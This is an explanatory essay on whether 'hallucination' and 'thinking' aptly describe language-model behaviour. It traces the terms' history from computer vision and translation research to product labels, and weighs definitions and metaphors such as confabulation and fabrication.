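# "Hallucination" and "thinking" as descriptions of what language models do

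## What a language model computes, and what the disputed words could describe

A large language model is a computer program that generates continuations of a piece of text. Companies have built products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini around these models. People commonly say that a model "hallucinates" when it states something false in a confident tone, and that it "thinks" when it writes out some working before its answer. The companies use the words too. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post on OpenAI's website, defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements from a language model, and reports results for a model named "gpt-5-thinking-mini".

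Both words originally described people and animals. In medicine and everyday speech, a hallucination is a vivid perception of something that is not there, and thinking is what a person does when working on a chess problem or a tax form. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether either word fits a system that learned to predict text. A neutral name for what people call a hallucination is "false output", which means a model's statement that is false or not supported by the source it should be based on.

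### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (Pietsch 2026, *Words as Difference Makers*), and some current models use more than 200,000. The model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the text so far. This is called next-token prediction. A forward pass is one run of the network, from input text to one set of probabilities.

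*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how each pass works. The network turns the current token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends it through a stack of layers that adjust it step by step. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, and the layers between them combine the information at that position. A last step converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. Eleven tokens take eleven passes through the same weights (the numbers that training has fixed), and each pass stores intermediate results for later passes to use. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the pass at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers.

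To turn these probabilities into text, a separate and much simpler routine picks one token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. This step is called sampling. The routine adds the token to the text, and the network runs again. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, describes a simple chatbot as a "bare-bones" model inside two loops. The inner loop samples tokens one at a time until the reply is complete, and the outer loop alternates between the user's messages and the replies. Shanahan points out in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that outside those loops, the model is only a function from tokens to probabilities.

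### A worked example

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

An example with invented numbers can show how such answers come about. Suppose a user asks for the birthday of Mara Ellingsen, an imaginary botanist whose date of birth is not in the training text, and then for the birthday of Albert Einstein, whose date of birth appears in it thousands of times. The reply to either question can start with a month or with the "I" of "I don't know".

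| Next token (all figures invented) | Ellingsen | Einstein |
|---|---|---|
| "March" | 12% | 98% |
| "June" | 10% | 0.1% |
| the other ten months together | 73% | 0.9% |
| "I" | 5% | 1% |
| "14", once "March" is in place | 6% | 99% |

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) writes this as p(x₁…x_K) = ∏ p(x_k | x₁…x_{k−1}). The probability of "March 14" is therefore 0.12 × 0.06, or about 0.7%, for Ellingsen and 0.98 × 0.99, or about 97%, for Einstein.

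Now suppose that the model samples "March 14" for both people, so the user sees the same two tokens each time. The date is right for Einstein but wrong for Ellingsen, who in this story was born on 9 October, a date to which the model gave 0.3%. Of a thousand replies about her, some 950 would name a date and about three would name the right one. A user can't tell from a single reply that the model gave "March 14" a probability of 97% for Einstein and 0.7% for Ellingsen, but a user who asked several times would probably notice the dates changing, as they did with DeepSeek-V3.

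A model can print a false date even without random sampling. A routine that always took the most probable token would print "March 14" (12%) for Ellingsen every time and never "I don't know" (5%). When sampling is random, chance determines which false date appears. The mathematical results address why a model gives so much probability to dates and why some false output must follow from that.

### Where the probabilities come from

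Developers train a model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they take a large body of text, hide the next token, run the network and compare its probabilities with the hidden token. The penalty, or loss, is −log q, where q is the probability the network gave to that token. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 when q is 0.5 and 4.6 when q is 0.01. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this across billions of words. The text has no labels for true and false, as OpenAI notes, and gives the network only examples of fluent language.

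Continuing a document well can require more than knowing which words tend to go together. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a document that contains the problem 347 × 28 and the start of a worked solution. Continuing that document correctly requires a procedure for multiplication.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, adjusting the weights so that replies they prefer, such as helpful and accurate ones, become more probable and others less so. Success now depends on these preferences rather than on matching existing text, but the model still outputs next-token probabilities.

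Engineers don't write the steps a trained network follows to get from input to output. Researchers who look inside find patterns of activity. They call a pattern a representation if it carries information about something and later computation uses it. In Beckmann and Butlin's simplified account of how a model processes "Michael Jordan plays", a pattern for "Michael" passes to the position of "Jordan", and the two combine into a pattern for the athlete. That pattern activates another for playing basketball, which raises the probability of "basketball" as the next word. If an observer could identify a topic from a pattern but nothing later in the network depended on that pattern, it would not be a representation.

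Written reasoning is the text a model produces before its answer. Many products label it "thinking", and researchers call it chain of thought. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) quotes an influential definition of chain of thought by Wei and colleagues as "a series of intermediate natural language reasoning steps that lead to the final output". The model generates these tokens in the same sampling loop as any others, and each becomes input for later passes. Written reasoning for 347 × 28 might contain the partial products 6,940 and 2,776, which later passes can add to get 9,716. The text feeds into the answer, but it may not describe what determined the answer. The degree to which it does is called its faithfulness.

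### Three meanings of "prediction"

"It only predicts the next token" is probably the most common argument against describing language models in mental terms. "Predicts" here can refer to the training objective, the form of the output, or the computation that the network learned in order to predict well, and what is true of one of these may not be true of the others.

The objective is the loss that training lowers. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) distinguishes two activities that are both called next-token prediction. In training, the network predicts each token from genuine text. In use, it predicts from text that includes its own earlier output, so a wrong month, once sampled, becomes part of the input to the next pass. A one-token objective can also affect longer passages. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) offers a proof that minimising next-token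 loss can yield models whose text a test with limited computing power cannot distinguish from the training text. Post-training introduces a different objective.

A language model outputs a list of probabilities for the next token, and this form of output puts very little constraint on the computation that produces it. Kalai and colleagues observe that one can rewrite any probability distribution over texts as a series of next-word probabilities. They add that, in purely statistical terms, this is no more significant than the fact that people speak one word at a time. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) proves a stronger result, that even very simple next-token predictors can compute anything a computer can, given the right training data. The theorem does not establish which computation a particular model has learned.

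*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) argues that the slogan hides this learned computation. It imagines two models, one trained on baseball questions and the other on baking advice. Both have the same objective and form of output, but the baseball model can list the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s and is hopeless at explaining how to whisk an egg. Saying that both models predict tokens doesn't explain this difference. The paper was responding to an earlier one by Shanahan, who had written that many tasks demanding intelligence "can be reduced to next-token prediction". Shanahan has since said that "cast as" would have been better than "reduced to", which narrows the disagreement considerably.

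A network that has stored the answer to 347 × 28 and a network that works it out could have the same loss on that line of text and print the same digits. Any argument that a model cannot think because it predicts text, or must be thinking because it predicts well, therefore also needs a premise about how the model computes its predictions.

### What the verb could be said of

*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) describes how a chat window presents one name, one column of text and one "I", while the system behind it may include weights, retrieved memories, safety classifiers, search tools and calls to several models. The paper argues that anyone who infers a mental state from a report has to specify the bearer, the thing supposed to be in that state. When "think" or "hallucinate" is applied to such a system, the verb has at least four possible subjects.

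One possibility is that the words describe the text. The nouns fit text easily. An editor can say that a paragraph contains two hallucinations, and a product can label a block of prose "thinking." The verbs "hallucinate" and "think" fit less well, because a paragraph does not do anything.

In the Ellingsen case, the first forward pass gives "March" a probability of 12% and "June" 10%. These probabilities don't assert a date, and they are a reasonable summary of ignorance of the date. Someone who says that the pass itself hallucinates would have to point to something inside it, perhaps a representation of a date, and someone who says that it thinks would have to point to steps between its layers.

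To generate many tokens, a language model runs repeated forward passes, samples a token after each one, and feeds the growing text into the next. False statements and written reasoning first appear at the scale of this whole process.

The disputed words could also describe the assistant that the user meets. Marks and colleagues distinguish "the Assistant", a character whose lines the model predicts, from the deployed AI system. They consider it risky to attribute beliefs to the model but sensible to attribute them to the character, much as readers do with people in a story. The deployed product can also include tools such as web search. If its search tool fetches a web page with the wrong birthday and the reply repeats it, the product has misinformed the user, although the reply follows its source.

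Philosophers disagree about which of these could have mental states. According to Keeling and Street's *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026), Jonathan Birch allows that a single pass might have momentary ones but regards the lasting character as an illusion, because one step of a conversation may run in Vancouver and the next in Virginia, with only the transcript connecting them. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the links between passes carry far more than the transcript does. They consider both the model as it runs one conversation and the stable personas it adopts to be strong candidates. Keeling and Street locate the character in the exchange between user and model, not in any network. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers holds that users talk to a virtual entity tied to a conversation's thread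 of memory. Two people could therefore agree on every number in the Ellingsen table and still disagree about whether anything was thinking, because they had different candidates in mind.

### Four ways a word can be apt

Even with the subject fixed, people ask different things of a word.

The most demanding standard is literal truth, which requires the word to apply in its ordinary sense. The ordinary sense of "hallucinate" involves perceptual experience. Researchers can stipulate a technical sense in which "the model hallucinated" is true by definition whenever the output is a plausible falsehood. Kalai and colleagues use the word this way, while noting that the phenomenon "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience". LaCroix and colleagues worry that the word still suggests its everyday sense. Shanahan prefers to ask when a use is appropriate rather than what a thing really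 is. He traces "belief" to everyday situations, such as when someone walks over to a pot, looks in, and changes what they say about the water. He thinks fewer caveats are needed as systems gradually gain cameras, tools and bodies.

A word may instead describe something that works like the thing it usually names. A computer virus is called a virus because it copies itself using a host, as a biological virus does. Suppose a user mentions a personal detail early in a conversation and a later reply uses it. In this sense, "the model remembered" is apt if a representation of the detail played roughly the role that a memory plays in a person.

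In predictive use, a word only has to help people anticipate what the system will do. Shanahan's example is telling a colleague that ChatGPT "knows you're a computer scientist", which is simpler than describing weights and strings and prepares the colleague for what the system will do next. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) uses it as a working definition of belief, under which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it predicts its behaviour. The same paper warns that this method is harder to apply to language models than to people or animals, because a change of context easily changes the apparent belief and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

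Philosophers disagree about whether a description needs more than predictive success to be literally true. Keeling and Street argue that, on Dennett's view, a character has mental states if attributing them gives efficient, accurate and robust predictions that lower-level descriptions cannot match, and nothing further is needed. A philosopher who thinks that belief requires a certain inner mechanism, or that hallucination requires experience, will accept the predictions but not use the word.

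Finally, a word can be apt in the sense that it doesn't mislead readers. "The sun rises at six" is astronomically false but misleads nobody. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats "reasoning" and "hallucination" as convenient shorthand that may mislead, for instance by suggesting that a system knows the truth and has had a momentary lapse. Whether a reader draws that conclusion may depend on whether they are an engineer or someone looking up a drug dose.

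The later sections test "hallucinate" and "think" against these standards. Conceptual analysis mainly helps to judge whether the words are literally true, and measurements inside networks help to judge whether a model works in a way similar to what the words normally describe. Tests of behaviour show whether the words help predict what a model will do, and experiments with readers show whether the words mislead.

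## Records of use: how "hallucination" and "thinking" entered the field, and what papers mean by them

Computer vision researchers used "hallucination" for something they wanted a program to do, years before anyone used it for a chatbot's mistakes. People were already disputing the use of "thinking" for computers in the 1940s, and in 2024 the word became the name of a product feature. Dated papers, dictionary entries and product pages show what people meant by these words and roughly when the meaning changed. They are not evidence of what goes on inside a network, because researchers can adopt a word for convenience, or half as a joke, and then keep it.

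### From useful detail to an invented link

In 1986 Eric Mjolsness titled his Caltech doctoral dissertation *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*. The word "hallucination" became common in computer vision after Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade published a method for "hallucinating faces" in 1999. Their program turned a small, blurred picture of a face into a larger, sharper one, using what it had learned about other faces to fill in detail missing from the original.

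*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) credits Baker and Kanade with the first use of "hallucination" in computer vision, although Mjolsness had used the word 13 years earlier. The survey notes that the word had a positive meaning in that field. Its uses included filling in missing parts of a picture and synthesising new images, abilities that researchers wanted to exploit.

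Sharpening an image of a face is nearly the same operation that people now complain about in chatbots, since in both cases a program adds plausible detail that its input does not determine. The sharpened face may well have the wrong eyebrows, but the user asked for a guess and knows that it is one.

An early use of "hallucinated" for generated text appears in a blog post by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). Karpathy had trained a recurrent network, an older kind of language model, to predict Wikipedia text one character at a time. One sample of its output included a link to a Yahoo web page that did not exist, and Karpathy mentioned that the model had "hallucinated" the address. The remark reads as more amused than critical, since nobody was relying on the link and the purpose of the exercise was to see what new text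 the network would produce.

### Translations and summaries that leave their source

Researchers began using "hallucination" to name a fault when they applied it to tasks in which the output should follow a given text. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained separate German-to-English systems on legal texts, medical texts, computer manuals, the Koran and film subtitles, then tested each on the other kinds of text. The neural system trained on computer manuals translated "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you") as "Switches to paused", and the one trained on the Koran translated it as "Take heed of your own souls".

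Both translations are good English but unrelated to the German. An older statistical system, trained on the medical texts, produced "Schaue by dich around", which is useless, but a reader can see that it is wrong. Koehn and Knowles worried that "hallucinated content" would mislead people who use machine translation to get the gist of a document. They used the phrase in passing and did not define it.

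Google researchers led by Katherine Lee made hallucination a subject of study in 2018, when they examined how small changes to an input sentence could produce a translation unrelated to it. Histories of the term disagree about its origin. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) attributes the original notion to Lee's group. *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) begins its list of definitions with Koehn and Knowles, and presents their remark about fluent but unrelated translations as a definition of "AI hallucination", a term that Koehn and Knowles did not define.

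Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) defined hallucination more carefully for summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, they count a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the input document. They divide the unsupported material into intrinsic hallucinations, which misuse material from the document, and extrinsic hallucinations, which add material that isn't in it. Later papers have used the same division.

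Their example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative politician, winning his party's nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary called his rival Sadiq Khan the "former London mayor". The article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor but does not say that he had held it, so the error is intrinsic. Another system wrote about "Nigel Goldsmith". The article mentions no Nigel, so this error is extrinsic.

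Another system correctly dated the election to 2016, but the article did not give the year. The date is still a hallucination under the definition, and Maynez and colleagues call such cases "factual hallucinations". The journalist who wrote the BBC's own summary had added the same date, so even a true, useful statement written by a person can count as a hallucination.

Maynez and colleagues measured how often this happens by collecting five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 articles, four from machines and one from a journalist. Three trained annotators compared every summary with its article and marked unsupported words. More than 70% of the summaries contained some. Most of the unsupported material was extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic material was also factually wrong. So although "unsupported by the document" and "false" are different standards, they would usually have led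 to the same verdict on these systems, which may have made it easier for the field to shift from the first standard to the second.

The same 2020 paper uses "hallucinate" both for errors in summaries and in its older sense. Maynez and colleagues write that open-ended generation, such as continuing a story, "requires the model to hallucinate text". They also defend additions to a summary that are true and improve it.

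The survey by Ji and colleagues collected this work across summarisation, dialogue, question answering, translation and image captioning. It defines hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Its two kinds differ slightly from the earlier ones. An intrinsic hallucination now contradicts the source, as when a summary dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 and the article gives 2019. An extrinsic hallucination is one the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as a mention of Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine in the summary of an article that doesn't mention China.

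The change affects borderline cases. Maynez and colleagues classed "former London mayoral candidate Zac Goldsmith" as intrinsic because the phrase recombines words from the article, but they noted that the article does not confirm the description. Under the later scheme, the phrase would be extrinsic if the article neither confirms nor contradicts it. Two papers that report rates of "intrinsic hallucination" may therefore have counted different things.

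Using the source-based definition, Ji and colleagues also count it as a form of hallucination when a model reproduces someone's real email address from its training data, because the address was not in the input. The harm in this case comes from the address being accurate, and few people outside the field would recognise it as hallucination.

### How the world replaced the source

A person who asks a chatbot for a botanist's birthday usually supplies no document for the answer to follow. Ji and colleagues addressed a version of this problem when they discussed question answering. They found no standard definition of hallucination for that task yet, and took the source to be "world knowledge". Under that reading, "unfaithful to the source" means the same as "false".

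Maleki and colleagues' dated list of definitions shows roughly when this happened. Of the 18 definitions from 2017 to 2020, 16 compare the output with an input, a source or a reference text. Of the 14 from 2021, six mention no such text and refer to false statements, fictional content or a mismatch with the real world. The count puts the change before ChatGPT, though it depends on the accuracy of Maleki and colleagues' paraphrases. Meta was already using the newer sense in July 2021, when it warned that its chatbot BlenderBot 2 was prone to hallucinations, which it explained as "confident statements that are not true".

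ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 then brought the word into other fields. For their review, Maleki and colleagues searched fourteen databases, including PubMed, Scopus, IEEE Xplore and Google Scholar, for material from January 2013 to October 2023. They checked the 3,753 resulting records by hand and kept 333 that defined hallucination for language models, either in their own words or by drawing on another paper. They found hardly any definitions from outside computer science that predated ChatGPT.

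In the final set, 88 definitions came from writing about academia and 82 from writing about health, together just over half. Another 19 came from summarisation and 4 from translation, the fields where the technical sense had developed. So by late 2023, most of the people defining the word worked on problems that the original definition was not designed for.

Maleki and colleagues conclude that no consistent definition exists. Even within translation, they found that writers variously described hallucinated output as irrelevant, inadequate, or abnormal. Some of the definitions they list attribute mental states to the model. In one from 2022, the model asserts inaccurate facts that it "falsely believes to be correct", and one from 2023 refers to a "distortion of perception". These are wordings that authors chose when introducing a term, not findings.

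The review's search phrases favour papers that use the words "AI" and "hallucination" together. Maleki and colleagues also used ChatGPT 3.5 to extract the key points for each field from the definitions they collected. The resulting summaries sound rather alike, and it is hard to know how much of the similarity comes from the definitions and how much from ChatGPT. But an appendix contains the full definitions, so the finding of disagreement doesn't depend on the summaries.

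Pranav Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP*. They examined how 103 publications in language-processing research characterised hallucination and found no agreed meaning. They also surveyed 171 practitioners about how they understood the word. Many preferred a different term, and "fabrication" was a popular choice. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) put the share preferring "fabrication" in that survey at 40.46%. Their own audit of 91 papers found that only 35% define hallucination as confident or plausible error. No whole number of people out of 171 gives exactly 40.46%, so the percentage must have a different base, perhaps the number of answers to one question. Without knowing the base, the share can only be given as about two in five.

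Kim and colleagues also report from the earlier audit that the proportion of papers that define the term has fallen steadily since 2021. Writers apparently assume that everyone knows what it means, even though the audits show that people use it in different senses.

### A company, two dictionaries and a standards agency

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, uses "hallucination" in both senses. It calls false information about the world, produced without reference to a particular input, an "open-domain" hallucination, and a summary that includes material not found in the article a "closed-domain" one. OpenAI uses the word despite conceding in a footnote that it may suggest that the model is like a person, and that this can give readers a wrong idea of how the model learns.

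The Cambridge Dictionary chose "hallucinate" as its word of the year for 2023 and added a sense in which an artificial intelligence hallucinates when it produces false information. Dictionary.com made the same choice, and Maleki and colleagues note that it recorded a 46% rise in searches for the word. The Cambridge definition covers any false information, whether or not it contradicts a source or sounds plausible, which makes it broader than nearly all the research definitions.

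A dictionary entry is good evidence that enough people use a word in a certain way for that use to be correct English, as in "the chatbot hallucinated a court case." Lexicographers wrote the entry for this sense without examining any neural networks, and someone who denies that a chatbot perceives anything can still accept it.

The *Generative AI Profile*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in July 2024, lists "confabulation" among the risks of generative AI and defines it as the production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content. It treats "hallucination" and "fabrication" as colloquial terms for this, and notes that some commenters objected to both for giving human characteristics to a machine.

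NIST's choice, "confabulation", is also borrowed from psychology. Clinicians use it for false accounts that some patients give without meaning to deceive, often after damage to memory. Maleki and colleagues point out that "confabulation" and "delusion", two of the alternatives they collected, are also connected to mental illness. They are more favourable to "fabrication", "stochastic parroting" (repeating patterns from training data without understanding) and "hasty generalization" (the fallacy of drawing a strong conclusion from too few cases).

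### One reply, two verdicts

Liu and colleagues think "hallucination" is too well established to ban, and propose a definition general enough to cover the other definitions. They start with a model that is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while one who works on general question answering might not, because the reply is true.

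According to Liu and colleagues, the two researchers made different choices about three things their definitions leave unstated. The first is the reference world, which is whatever settles what counts as true for the task, such as a document, a database, a chess position or the real world. Liu and colleagues write it as a set of possible states, a set of possible interaction histories, and rules about which combinations can occur. The second is the view function, which picks out the part of that world available to the model. The third is the conflict policy, which determines what prevails when sources disagree.

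Once these are set, an evaluator breaks the output into separate claims and labels each one true, false or unknown. A truth function T(x, c) gives the status of claim c for input x under the chosen reference world and policy. The output contains a hallucination if T(x, c) is false for at least one claim. Liu and colleagues work through four other cases this way, and the same procedure gives the following result for Holmes.

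| | Summary researcher | Question-answering researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Reference world | What the passage states | Facts about the real world |
| View | The passage | The passage, plus what the model learned in training |
| Conflict policy | The passage overrides outside knowledge | Real facts override the passage |
| "Holmes is a fictional character" | Unknown | True |
| "Holmes has no real address" | False | True |
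| Verdict | Hallucination | No hallucination |

The researchers agree on what the reply says. Once each has stated a reference world and a policy, they can disagree only about which choice suits the task. Stating these choices also helps readers compare published error rates. A claim that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" has no definite meaning without them, and a technique that helps a model follow documents may not improve its answers to questions about the world.

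The view function doesn't affect the Holmes verdict, but it matters when someone wants to know why a false claim arose or how to prevent it. Giving a model web search changes the information available to it, but not the facts it should match.

Liu and colleagues say that their definition covers the earlier ones, but one earlier case fits only with an added rule. Maynez and colleagues counted the summary that correctly placed the London election in 2016 as a hallucination, because the article did not give the year. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, only false claims count as hallucinations, and a claim that the reference world leaves open is "unknown". For example, they mark a model's population figure for Freedonia, an invented country, as unknown because their documents don't give the population. To count the 2016 claim as a hallucination, an evaluator would have to add the rule that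 anything the article omits is false. The framework allows such a rule, but its main definition doesn't include it. The definition also excludes vague or hedged claims. A reply that a date is "likely" correct can't be assessed unless it includes something checkable, such as a probability of 70%.

A further difficulty is that Liu and colleagues describe the definition in terms of what happens inside the model. They summarize it as "inaccurate (internal) world modeling" that a user can observe. Elsewhere they write that hallucinations are errors that correspond to "incorrect beliefs", and they set aside cases in which a model may register its own uncertainty but has learned to produce confident answers anyway. But the formal definition mentions only the claims in the output and the reference world that an evaluator has chosen, so it can be applied without examining the network's internals.

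The false birthday "March 14" for the invented botanist Mara Ellingsen is a hallucination under the formal definition. It is unclear whether this very ordinary kind of false output also counts as one under the account based on incorrect beliefs, because the probabilities behind it looked like ignorance of the date rather than a mistaken belief that she was born in March.

Liu and colleagues nearly concede the point when they discuss chess. They write that a model could have an excellent internal model of the board and still hallucinate by making overconfident statements, or have a poor one and avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. This fits their formal definition but undercuts their phrase about internal world modelling. It seems best to keep the definition as a tool for evaluators and treat the phrase as a hypothesis about causes, which would need measurements of the network to support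 it.

### How "thinking" became something to switch on

The dispute over whether computers think is much older. In 1949 Edmund Berkeley published a popular book about computers titled *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, dismissed the question of whether machines can think as too meaningless to discuss. He nevertheless predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. People now speak that way, some decades later than he predicted, but others still contradict them.

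The current use of "thinking" has a more practical origin. In 2021 Maxwell Nye and colleagues, working mostly at Google, trained language models to write out intermediate steps before answering. They called the space for these steps a "scratchpad", which describes a place to write rather than a mental process. Jason Wei and colleagues introduced "chain of thought" in January 2022. A few months later, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt raised one OpenAI model's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7%.

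In the prompt "let's think step by step," the word "think" is part of the input. It makes some continuations more probable, presumably because people who write that phrase tend to follow it with worked steps. The result shows that the word is useful to include, which would be true whether or not language models think.

OpenAI applied "thinking", a word already used in prompts, to a product on 12 September 2024, when it released a preview of its model o1. The announcement introduced a series of models "designed to spend more time thinking before they respond". A companion post, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, compared o1's use of a chain of thought to a person thinking for a long time about a difficult question. ChatGPT displayed a line saying that the model had "thought for" some number of seconds. Users could open a summary of the written reasoning, but OpenAI hid the original text.

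OpenAI's technical documentation for software developers calls the same hidden text "reasoning tokens" and explains that customers pay for them as output. Developers therefore see it described as more text generated by the model, whereas the chat window tells users that the model has been thinking.

Other companies soon adopted the label:

- Google released an experimental model named Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in December 2024, and in March 2025 presented Gemini 2.5 as a family of "thinking models".
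- DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published its R1 model in January 2025. Its training template asked the model to place its reasoning between a pair of markers labelled "think".
- Anthropic added an "extended thinking" mode to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and let developers set a "thinking budget", measured in tokens.
- OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, combined a fast model with one called "GPT-5 thinking". Software chose between them, and a user could influence the choice by typing "think hard about this".

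In these pages "thinking" names a block of text, a length of time, a setting, a quantity that customers can limit, and a model. Most of these uses are harmless. A budget of 16,000 thinking tokens, for example, limits how much text the model may generate before it answers, and anyone can check whether the software stays within it. OpenAI's comparison with a person goes further, because it suggests that the text does for the model what thinking does for someone working on a hard problem. Anthropic was more guarded when it introduced extended thinking, and said it did not know for certain whether the visible text represented what was going on in the model.

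In a study for *Technical Communication Quarterly*, Jo Mackiewicz, Jeanine Aune and colleagues examined how journalists write about AI. They searched the News on the Web corpus, which contains more than 20 billion words from English-language news sites in 20 countries, for mental verbs such as "knows", "learns" and "needs" with "AI" or "ChatGPT" as the subject.

Such pairings were uncommon. The most frequent verb with "AI" was "needs", with 661 instances, and the most frequent with "ChatGPT" was "knows", with 32. Many of the sentences with "needs", such as those saying that AI needs large amounts of data, are no more psychological than "the car needs petrol". Others are about what people ought to do, such as those saying that AI needs to be regulated. Mackiewicz and colleagues conclude that news writers attribute human qualities to AI less often than one might expect, and that the strength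 of these attributions depends on context, so counting verbs alone would exaggerate them.

The search terms could also lead to an undercount. A journalist who has named ChatGPT once will often continue with "it" or "the chatbot", and a search by name would not find a sentence such as "it thinks the bridge is in Leeds".

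## Conceptual analysis: hallucination, confabulation or bullshit

Critics of the word "hallucination" have usually proposed another word. In 2023 Benj Edwards, a journalist at the technology site Ars Technica, preferred "confabulation". In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, rejected both words and proposed "bullshit". In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) trace these replacements and recommend an end to them, because they think all three words make false output harder to understand.

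People who debate these words start from what a word means when applied to humans, then consider whether a language model meets the same conditions. This method can show that a word implies perception or a motive, for example, but showing that a model lacks either also requires evidence about the model. The dispute over "bullshit" in particular depends on a factual claim about models.

### Hallucination as perception without a stimulus

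Psychologists and philosophers commonly define a hallucination as a perceptual experience without a sensory stimulus. Someone who hears a voice in an empty room is hallucinating, while someone who misreads a road sign is not, because the sign is there. Hallucinations can be a symptom of schizophrenia, Parkinson's disease or Alzheimer's disease. Many people with no diagnosis have them too, for instance after a bereavement.

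The best case for applying the word "hallucination" to machines is that their output, like a hallucination, can have content that corresponds to nothing outside it. One early system translated the German for "Look around you" as "Take heed of your own souls", which matches nothing in the source. The German sentence is the counterpart of the stimulus in perception. The similarity is closer still when a program that captions photographs describes a dog that isn't there.

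"Hallucination" fits less well when a user asks for a botanist's birthday without supplying a document, because there is then no stimulus to report. The word therefore suited translation and summarising, where researchers first used it to describe a fault, better than it suits most of its current uses.

Pantsar and Fabry judge the term "hallucination" by conceptual metaphor theory, which the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson introduced in 1980. The theory holds that a metaphor maps items from a familiar "source domain" to a "target domain" that someone wants to understand. People who say "I'm a little rusty today" map the condition of a machine to the condition of a mind. The metaphor succeeds if knowing about machines helps a listener understand the speaker's state. Pantsar and Fabry add three ways a metaphor can fail, and argue that "hallucination" fails in all three.

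| How a metaphor can fail | Example of failure | Objection to "hallucination" |
|---|---|---|
| The two domains are not similar enough | "Snakes are just big worms" leaves out that a snake can kill | Hallucinations are conscious perceptual experiences, and there is no evidence that chatbots have any |
| Nobody knows a workable mapping between them | "Mathematics is poetry" | Hallucination occurs in perception, but a chatbot's output is language production, which is a kind of action |
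| The source domain is itself unclear | "Life is hell" | Researchers define, classify and explain hallucinations in many different ways |

The point about consciousness is a good reason to deny that "the model hallucinated" is literally true in the ordinary sense, since anyone who affirms it would have to show that models have perceptual experiences. It is a weaker reason to reject the metaphor, because metaphors always join things of different kinds. We can call a mind rusty, for example, although it has no parts that could rust. A critic has to show that the metaphor relies on the missing feature. Calling a snake a big worm, for instance, could mislead someone about whether it is dangerous.

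The point about language production is a stronger objection to the term "hallucination", at least for chatbots. A model processes the whole conversation before it produces a token, which is a little like perception. But in the birthday case the error was not in processing the prompt, which named Mara Ellingsen, because the reply is about her. The error was in producing a date, and a perceptual notion of hallucination does not cover that.

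The complaint that researchers disagree about hallucination is in tension with the other two. Pantsar and Fabry say that hallucinations are, by definition, conscious and perceptual. If researchers agree on that much, they agree enough to support a metaphor. The disagreements Pantsar and Fabry list are mostly about which cases to include and what causes them, such as whether psychologists should treat hearing voices as the standard case. The metaphor doesn't require settling these questions, just as people can call a town a desert for bookshops without knowing how climatologists classify deserts.

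A defender of "hallucination" might add that the metaphor draws on the everyday idea, not the scientific one. Pantsar and Fabry reply that researchers should prefer precise concepts where they have them, and that everyday concepts vary from person to person. As evidence, they cite studies of how people understand "pain", "lying" and "vision". None of these studies is about "hallucination", so the reply rests on an analogy.

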